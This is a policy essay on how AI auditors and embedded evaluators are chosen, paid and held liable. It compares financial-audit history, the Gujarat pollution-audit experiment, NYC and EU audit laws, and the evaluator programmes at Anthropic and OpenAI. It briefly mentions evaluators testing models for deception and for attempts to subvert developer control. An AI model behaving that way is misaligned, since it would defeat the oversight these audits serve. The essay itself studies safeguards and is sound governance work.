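Koivula and Tlaie's reading is that Andersen looked the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client, which fits the treatment of Bass well. Fees may not explain everything, though. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld important information about one of the partnerships.

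A cap on each client's share of the auditor's income would not have prevented Andersen's dependence on Enron. Enron paid Andersen $52 million, which was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion and far below the usual caps of 10% or 15%. The dependence was concentrated in the Houston office, where Enron was the lead partner's main client. An AI audit firm could also stay under the cap while the person signing the report relied on one developer for most of her work.

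The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which applies to companies listed on US stock markets:

- Auditors may not sell their audit clients most other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems.
- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires and oversees the auditor and sets its pay.
- The lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years, though the firm can stay.
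- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can punish them. Levies on listed companies and brokers fund it.

The audited company still pays the auditor. The PCAOB found that 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 had a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. This figure overstates the rate across all audits because the inspectors concentrate on risky ones, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, the rate is high for two decades after the reform.

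Inspecting auditors seems to help. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not, among foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The client paid the auditor in both groups, so the difference came from the possibility of inspection. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

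### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on changing who chooses and pays comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group the old system continued. In the other they made four changes:

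1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random 20% sample and repeated the auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors were therefore wrongly clearing about 52 of every 100 plants. Their readings also clustered just below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, as one would expect if many auditors wrote down a number that would pass.

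Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also polluted less, which matters because more honest reports would be of little use if nobody acted on them. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

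The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed or whether central payment would have worked alone. In the example of the $300,000 contract, moving the payment to a central fund would achieve nothing if the developer still picked the auditor, because the auditor would still lose its next four years of work if it wrote a damaging report.

### What carries over to AI

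Gujarat's plants had a legal limit on emissions, and a second technician could return to the same chimney and repeat the measurement. Hiring tools are fairly similar, because a back-checker could run the same version of the tool on a fresh sample of applicants and compare the error rates with the auditor's.

A back-check can cover only part of a frontier model's audit. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused 97 of 100 requests for help with a weapon. A second team could repeat the test on a stored copy of the model. A result of 96 would confirm the report, while a result of 70 would need explaining. But if the auditor concludes from this and other evidence that the overall risk is low, the second team can't check that judgment by repeating a test. Similarly, a back-check of the pathogen quiz would confirm that the model scored 74% but would not show whether the quiz measures the danger.

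The small number of companies is another difficulty. The false reports in Gujarat were obvious because hundreds of readings clustered just below the limit. Five audits of five frontier developers could never show such a pattern, so a regulator would have to check each audit closely for leniency. Nobody could repeat the Gujarat experiment with five companies either, because the differences between them would hide the effect of the rules.

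The wish for repeat business probably influences AI auditors too. Like auditors of chimney emissions, they have a reason to keep their clients happy, and they have more room for judgment in what they report.

### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, shows that an audit mandate can fail before the auditor's independence matters. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

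The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by publishing no audit. Some may not have used such tools, and the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or outweighs the other factors in the decision, so an employer can argue that its tool isn't covered because recruiters treat the score as one factor among many. An employer worried about a bad result can make that argument more easily than it can find a lenient auditor.

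A bad result also has few direct consequences. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women. Its impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7, below the 0.8 that AI Audits USA describes as the usual warning level. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but doesn't prohibit it from using the tool, although other discrimination laws may.

The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, AI Audits USA reports.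 The team was in effect back-checking the regulator, and the gap between the two counts resembles the one in Gujarat, though some of the 17 may turn out to be lawful. The city has since promised to look for violations more actively.

These figures are much stronger evidence about scope and enforcement than about the effect of payment. Because so few audits have been published and the tools have not been independently retested, nobody can tell how many of the auditors were lenient.

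### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. To protect the auditor's independence, the act bans fees that depend on the result, restricts the auditor's consulting for the company on the audited subjects for 12 months before and after the audit, and requires a new auditor after ten years. A company whose report isn't fully positive must explain within a month how it will respond.

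Unlike the Illinois authorities, the European Commission runs its own detailed investigations, so its findings can serve as a check on the auditors. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the act. The Commission found that X's blue tick misled users about which accounts were verified, that its register of advertisements was inadequate, and that the company obstructed researchers' access to public data.

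The Commission set out all three complaints in July 2024, before the platforms published their first audit reports that November, so the audits didn't prompt the case. The case doesn't prove that X's auditor was lenient, because the auditor and the Commission were working at the same time. To judge an auditor fairly, one would have to check whether the Commission later found a breach of each duty the auditor had marked as met, for the same period and under the same standard. That works reasonably well for a specific duty, such as keeping a register of advertisements, but much less well for the act's broad duty to assess and reduce risks to society, on which two honest reviewers could easily disagree.

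The case does show the value of a regulator that can investigate for itself. If X's auditor had missed all three failings, the Commission would still have found them. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to test a model, so it could not find failings that an auditor missed that way.

### METR at Anthropic

Frontier developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal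 AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto a report.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's first assessment under high access took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't seem short of money from other sources.

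Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

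An assessor may use private facts to reach a conclusion, then publish it without the facts. Buck, an assessor at Redwood, calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as a criticism. When this happens, the public has to trust the assessor's judgment, so the less an assessor can publish, the more its independence matters.

There is some evidence that METR used its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research, and published this disagreement. An evaluator afraid of losing access might have left it out. But METR supported the company's main conclusion, so this was a fairly mild test of its independence.

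Gyges (2026) criticises the arrangement more harshly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written soon after Amodei's pledge in September. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges believes such ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors. The comparison with banks is weak because a bank can't revoke its government supervisors' authority.

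Anthropic also pays an evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Even if Anthropic's entire investment of $200 million a year went to Accenture in fees, it would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. As with Andersen, capping the client's share of income would not solve the problem, because Accenture's wider business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, and says it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

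### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a considerably narrower programme. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

The non-profit research laboratory Transluce sets out the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff whom OpenAI has individually approved can review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.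 The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints.

Transluce states that its access isn't "employee-like". It hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, though the details aren't final. So even without a fee, it could lose future work if it displeases the company it audits.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees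 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a failed test, Apollo would have to find the record itself or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence against it. The engineer might never speak up anyway. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that if employees who aren't on a pre-approved list contact the assessors, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that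 assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

METR's role is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which is some evidence of its independence, but assessing a company that might buy it could still compromise that independence.

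### California's Assure Act

California's AB 1 would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December and describes it in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The state would assign embedded evaluators to every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Because the threshold depends on spending, a company with a dangerous model couldn't escape the requirement by having no customers, as it could under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, such as orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

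| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Assure Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | The state |
| Who pays? | No fee; Anthropic supplies computing and workspace | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing and workspace | Not in the sponsor's summary |
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic's pledge sets the broad role | The two agree it; OpenAI decides on further access | The law would require independent oversight; the summary gives no details |
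| Who redacts? | Anthropic, but METR can disclose the effect | OpenAI, but Transluce can disclose the effect | Not in the sponsor's summary |
| Who can end the access? | Apparently Anthropic, since no law requires it | It ends after six weeks; the published terms don't mention ending it early | Not in the sponsor's summary |

The answers missing from the summary matter a lot, because a state-assigned evaluator might learn less than METR does now if the developer could restrict it to approved documents.

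The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of the bill and the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, but Congress could still override it. The draft Great American AI Act would limit state laws about AI development for three years and could conflict with some of California's proposals, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted.

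### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million.

This looks like enough money to pay for the audits. Contributions from five companies at the bottom of that range would raise about $50 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a continuing, high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year for each company. A developer's contribution would be very small compared with its spending on chips.

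Control of the fund is the harder problem. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the first money and that an independent non-profit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. If contributions were voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessor could threaten to leave the fund. The biggest spender would pay about five times as much as the smallest, so its threat would be the most serious. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would remove that threat, but it would require a law.

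A fund also can't make a developer grant access. METR and Transluce already work without fees, and the companies still decide what the evaluators may see. A legal right of access would help such evaluators more than a new source of income.

### Random assignment

If auditors are assigned at random, an auditor can't win next year's contract by being lenient this year. If there were three qualified firms, each would have a one-in-three chance of being assigned to a given developer, regardless of what the firm had written in earlier audits.

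The cost is that a developer may draw a weak auditor. Suppose the best of the three firms finds 80% of serious faults and the other two find 50% each. A random draw would find 60% on average:

(80% + 50% + 50%) / 3 = 60%

A developer that could choose its auditor might pick the best firm, which in this example finds 80% of the faults, while a randomly assigned firm finds 60% on average. But if the best firm reported only 60% of what it found because it hoped for a renewal, its report would include 48% of all the faults. Assuming that randomly assigned firms report everything they find, random assignment would do better whenever the chosen firm would report less than three-quarters of what it found.

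Conflicts of interest could also leave too few firms to draw from. If one of the three firms had recently advised the developer and another's lead auditor owned shares in the developer, only one firm would be left. Changing auditors often would also lose knowledge, since a new team needs weeks to understand a developer's systems. One solution would be to draw an auditor for three years and then exclude it from the next draw for that developer. Rules would still need to ban auditors from consulting for the developer and make them wait before taking a job there, because the hope of either can make an auditor lenient.

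For hiring tools, most of these drawbacks are small. There are many vendors and the tests are easier to learn, so the approach could closely follow Gujarat's, with a levy on vendors, random assignment of auditors, and back-checks on a fifth of the audits.

### Government appointment

A government can appoint evaluators with a legal right to stay, which a pooled fund can't do by itself. It can also pay them from taxes or a levy. The main drawbacks, as with any government evaluator, are that the state must compete for scarce specialists and that officials may want to favour or punish a particular company.

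Bank supervision, Amodei's own precedent, shows that supervisors can also become too deferential to companies that don't choose them or pay their salaries. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis, and he found this problem. People who work inside a company every day need its staff's cooperation and may come to see problems as the staff do. A state that embeds evaluators at AI developers should therefore move them between companies regularly and have a separate team recheck some of their findings.

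### What evaluators can do without a new law

Until such a law passes, evaluators can penalize developers that restrict them, for example by giving a company a bad rating for whatever it refuses to show. Buck points out that a company that is safer than its rating can then tell its staff that the assessor doesn't know what it is talking about. When AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers' safety practices, marked Google down on security partly for disclosing little, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible. If evaluators instead make a best guess about what they can't see, a company that is doing surprisingly badly gains by staying silent.

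Transluce has promised to publish every request and refusal. If OpenAI refused to show it the results of one safety test, readers would learn of the refusal, and Transluce would not have to guess the results.

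## Whether an audit should protect the developer or expose the auditor

An audit can also matter in a lawsuit after an AI system fails. Suppose the developer of the triage tool hires an auditor, who confirms that the tool's overall error rate is below 5%. The patient, whose condition the tool gets wrong 22% of the time, then has a stroke. She may sue the developer, which would like to use the audit report in its defence, and she may want to sue the auditor for missing the high error rate for her condition.

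### How much a passed audit could help the developer

The law could give a passed audit no weight, so that a jury never hears about it. It could treat the audit as evidence for the jury to weigh with everything else. It could create a presumption of reasonable care, so that the court assumes the developer was careful unless the patient shows otherwise. Or it could offer a safe harbour, which would defeat her claim if the developer had a valid certificate, however careless the developer had been.

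Stronger protection gives developers a better reason to pay for an audit. Suppose the audit costs $60,000 and the developer expects injury claims to cost it $100,000 on average. A safe harbour covering all those claims would save it $100,000. If the report served only as evidence and cut the expected cost by a quarter, it would save $25,000, which is less than the price of the audit, so a developer that cared only about lawsuits wouldn't buy it.

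But under the safe harbour, patients bear the $100,000 loss. The developer would also have no financial reason to run the $20,000 test of error rates by subgroup unless the auditor insisted on it. Patients therefore depend heavily on the quality of the audit. A narrower safe harbour could cover only harm from customers' misuse and leave the developer liable for its own mistakes.

The effect of a presumption depends on how hard it is to overcome. In a negligence case, the patient already has to prove that the developer was careless. A presumption that disappears once she produces some evidence of carelessness adds little to what she must prove. A presumption would matter much more if she needed unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

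### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813 began close to the strongest of these options and ended close to the weakest:

| Version | Effect in court | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Developers, deployers and users |
| May 2025 | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care | Developers |
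| January 2026 | None listed in the official summary | Nobody |
| September 2026, as enacted | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case | Either side |

Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A safe harbour would have given developers a reason to hire them. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presented legal protection as the reward for meeting voluntary standards.

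The committee's analysis strongly criticised the defence. It described a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. A deployer might also avoid investigating a certified system, since ignorance would help it show that any harm was unintentional. The analysis also warned that certifying bodies might lower their standards to compete for clients.

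The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that courts could already take good standards into account and shouldn't have to accept bad ones. The group has an interest in keeping lawsuits against developers possible, but its argument is sound. A coalition of technology and children's advocates pointed out that a developer could keep its defence even after the state had begun to act against its certifier.

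Industry groups opposed the bill too, despite the protection it offered. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about undefined terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established standards bodies.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption for developers only. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Because this was the weak kind of presumption, it would have changed few negligence cases.

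In October 2025, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that the next version of the bill would offer a different type of protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The California Legislature's January 2026 summary lists no protection. TechNet then complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives".

The wording on evidence was added in July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes it to unnamed "stakeholder feedback", so it is unclear who asked for it. By the time the bill passed, Freedman was emphasising trust instead of legal protection. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* quotes him as saying that verification gave companies "a credible way to show their system safeguards work as intended".

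Section 8898.4(b) of the final law makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the act "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts would probably have reached much the same result without this provision, since they already accept evidence of precautions without treating it as decisive. The patient could still argue that the audit did not cover her condition.

The law doesn't make clear which standards count. Earlier versions would have created a commission to publish them, but the California Legislature dropped the commission. The final act requires a state agency to identify existing standards while it writes its criteria for verifiers. Under the act, failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

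Connecticut has kept more of the original idea. The state may approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme, and their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

### When the report helps the patient

California's wording covers any audit done to the standard, including one with a bad result. Suppose the auditor told the developer about the 22% error rate in March, the developer changed nothing, and the patient had her stroke in June. The report would show that the developer knew about the danger, which would make carelessness much easier to prove and could support punitive damages. To prove that the 22% figure was correct, the patient might also need the auditor to testify, because courts restrict the use of written statements by people who aren't in court.

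This gives a developer a reason to ask for a narrow audit or mild wording. The developer may also have its lawyers commission the tests, since privilege protected Workday's bias data. Mandatory audits, such as those in Illinois, are harder to hide because developers must publish redacted reports. The FRONTIER Act would also make developers and verifiers keep the full assessments and supporting material for at least five years.

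Under the same bill, a developer's written response to its verifier could also become evidence. If the developer rejected a recommendation and the danger it addressed later injured people, the rejection would help the injured people in court. The bill exempts assessment reports held by the government from freedom of information requests, but its section on verification doesn't prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy of a report.

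Lawmakers could bar the use of audit reports in lawsuits so that auditors and staff would speak more freely. US aviation law compromises by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a damages case but letting them use its investigators' factual reports. Under a similar rule, the patient could show the jury the 22% error rate but not the auditor's opinion of it.

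### Immunity for licensed verifiers

*Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, reports that a number of commenters in the agency's consultation on AI accountability favoured a safe harbour, a form of legal protection, for researchers and perhaps some auditors. Some commenters doubted that AI companies should have one.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits if a catastrophic risk from a model they had assessed materialized. Under section 5(q), nobody could sue them for the loss under federal or state law, with one exception. The verifier would need to have held a licence at the time of the assessment, but losing it later wouldn't remove the protection.

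The bill, like the state laws, counts a risk as catastrophic only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. As a result, a verifier would apparently have immunity if it missed a fault that killed a thousand people but, oddly, not if it missed one that could kill ten at most.

The exception covers wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The bill borrows its definition from a 2005 law protecting makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The verifier must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and despite a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Recklessness doesn't meet this standard, and people who lost only property couldn't sue under the exception even if the verifier had lied.

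An injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the misconduct occurred and that it caused the injury. This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A verifier that had acted consistently with its duties and all applicable regulations and official guidance would win automatically.

The bill also delays discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Suppose a verifier's staff never ran the pathogen quiz and invented the score of 74%. Their emails might prove it, but the victims' families couldn't demand them until the verifier had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request. To get that far, the families would need a whistleblower, an official investigation or an obvious error in the published report.

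The bill prohibits verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting anything important, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers. A verifier that lied to federal officials could still face prosecution under general criminal law. The main penalty for carelessness is the loss of its licence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office doesn't mention the immunity.

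Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, expects verifiers to care about their reputations as well as their licences. Whether that is enough depends on how often anyone discovers bad work. Suppose a thorough assessment costs a verifier an extra $400,000 a year, and its licence is worth $5 million in future profits. A verifier that cared only about money would do the extra work only if skipping it raised the yearly chance of losing the licence by more than 8%:

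$400,000 / $5,000,000 = 0.08

Catastrophes are much rarer than that, so the threat would depend on the government frequently rechecking verifiers' work.

### *Ultramares v. Touche*

People have long worried that one mistake could ruin an auditor. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven approved the accounts of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, and gave it 32 signed copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. Stern was insolvent and had falsified its books. Ultramares, a company that lent Stern money after seeing the balance sheet, sued the accountants.

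In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants weren't liable for negligence to Ultramares, a lender. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a slip could otherwise create liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, because an auditor who certifies something without genuinely believing it may be liable even to strangers. The ruling leaves more room for lawsuits than the FRONTIER Act would, since it allowed a claim by a lender that had lost only money.

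Many American courts have allowed negligence claims by a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on the report. California is stricter. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), its supreme court held that a financial auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, though people the auditor meant to influence can sue over careless statements.

An employer that received the hiring tool's audit report before buying might fall into that group. The rejected applicant almost certainly wouldn't, because she never saw the report and lost only an interview.

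The patient has a better case because her injury is physical. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval she had relied on. The patient never saw the auditor's report, but the hospital may have relied on it when choosing the tool, and in many states the hospital's reliance could be enough.

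### The PIP breast implants

The litigation over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, shows how uncertain such claims can be. PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997, but the fraud went undiscovered until French inspectors visited in 2010. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. PIP collapsed and its insurance covered only harm in France, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland.

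One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the certification rules were meant to protect patients, but that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or examine business records. They had to investigate only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of when a notified body must pay compensation to national law.

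Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year because it saw no sign that anything had put TÜV Rheinland on notice. But in a health insurer's case in 2020, it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable for breaking its duties, and told a lower court to examine the facts.

A French court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent, more than 11 years after the fraud came to light.

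An AI auditor could face the same dispute if a developer showed it a safe model while selling customers another version. If auditors have a duty to investigate only after they see a warning sign, they have a reason not to look for one. EU rules for medical devices now require surprise audits at least once every five years. A similar rule for AI could require auditors to check, without notice, that the model they tested is the one in use.

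### Whether anyone would audit without protection

Supporters of immunity have a serious argument about cost. If a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer, a $1 billion judgment would equal 200 years of fees. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of such a judgment would have an expected cost of $1 million a year, a fifth of the fee. Victims would also have good reason to sue the verifier if the developer went bankrupt, as PIP did.

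Unlimited liability could also leave the market with verifiers that can't pay for their mistakes. A small verifier, like a small developer, can't lose more than its assets, while a large accounting firm has much more to lose and might refuse the work.

Still, little evidence suggests that AI auditors need complete immunity. Financial auditors face lawsuits from their clients and sometimes from investors, but they continue to audit companies. METR and Apollo Research have assessed frontier models without legal protection from Congress, though this is weaker evidence because they weren't making the formal judgments that the FRONTIER Act would require. This evidence doesn't justify protecting a verifier that recklessly approves a dangerous model.

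### What insurers cover

A verifier could insure itself against claims, but insurers are becoming more cautious about AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that most existing business policies are generally thought to cover AI because insurers wrote them before its rapid spread. In 2026, more than 60 insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from future policies. Regulators have approved over 80% of such requests.

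AIG, Great American and WR Berkley are among the insurers that sought to limit cover for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said AI was too much of a "black box".

Some specialist insurers offer cover, but CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re, one of these insurers, did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is still small compared with the damage from the catastrophes the FRONTIER Act addresses. These figures are for companies that build or use AI, and verifiers might find different terms.

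Insurers struggle to set prices because they can't see which models a customer uses or whether the customer's safeguards exist. Reliable audits would help, and CSIS recommends licensing verifiers partly for this reason. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports a similar argument that mandatory audits would let insurers write clearer policies. Getting started is a problem, though, because insurers want audits before they offer cover, and auditors may want cover before they do the audits.

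AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own verifiers. An insurer would then have its own money at stake when it judged a developer's safety. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that insurers also benefit from reducing risk after they sell a policy, because they pay fewer claims. But an insurer whose policy paid at most $50 million would have no more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident than a $50 million one.

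### Negligence with a limit on damages

Lawmakers could also make verifiers liable for careless work up to a fixed limit and require them to insure against that liability. Germany already caps a financial auditor's liability to a listed client at €16 million for ordinary negligence, with no cap for gross negligence. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to have appropriate liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability or does the assessment itself.

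Suppose the limit for an AI verifier is ten times its yearly fee, or $50 million, and a careless assessment adds a 1% yearly chance that the verifier loses both its licence and a lawsuit. Its expected loss would be $550,000, which is more than the $400,000 cost of doing the work properly:

0.01 × ($5 million + $50 million) = $550,000

Insurance weakens this incentive. If the insurer paid 90% of the damages, the verifier's expected loss would fall to $100,000, and cutting corners would save it money again. The insurer would therefore need to inspect the verifier's methods and charge careless firms at least $300,000 more a year. If the chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, even an uninsured verifier's expected loss would be only $55,000, so the government would still need to recheck assessments.

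A limit on liability also leaves most of the harm from a catastrophe uncompensated. If 200 people died, $50 million would provide $250,000 for each family, and the developer would have to pay the rest. This is a strong reason not to combine immunity for verifiers with a safe harbour for developers, because the families might then have nobody to sue.

CSIS proposes a federal backstop for losses that even the developer couldn't pay. It would be modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a limit.

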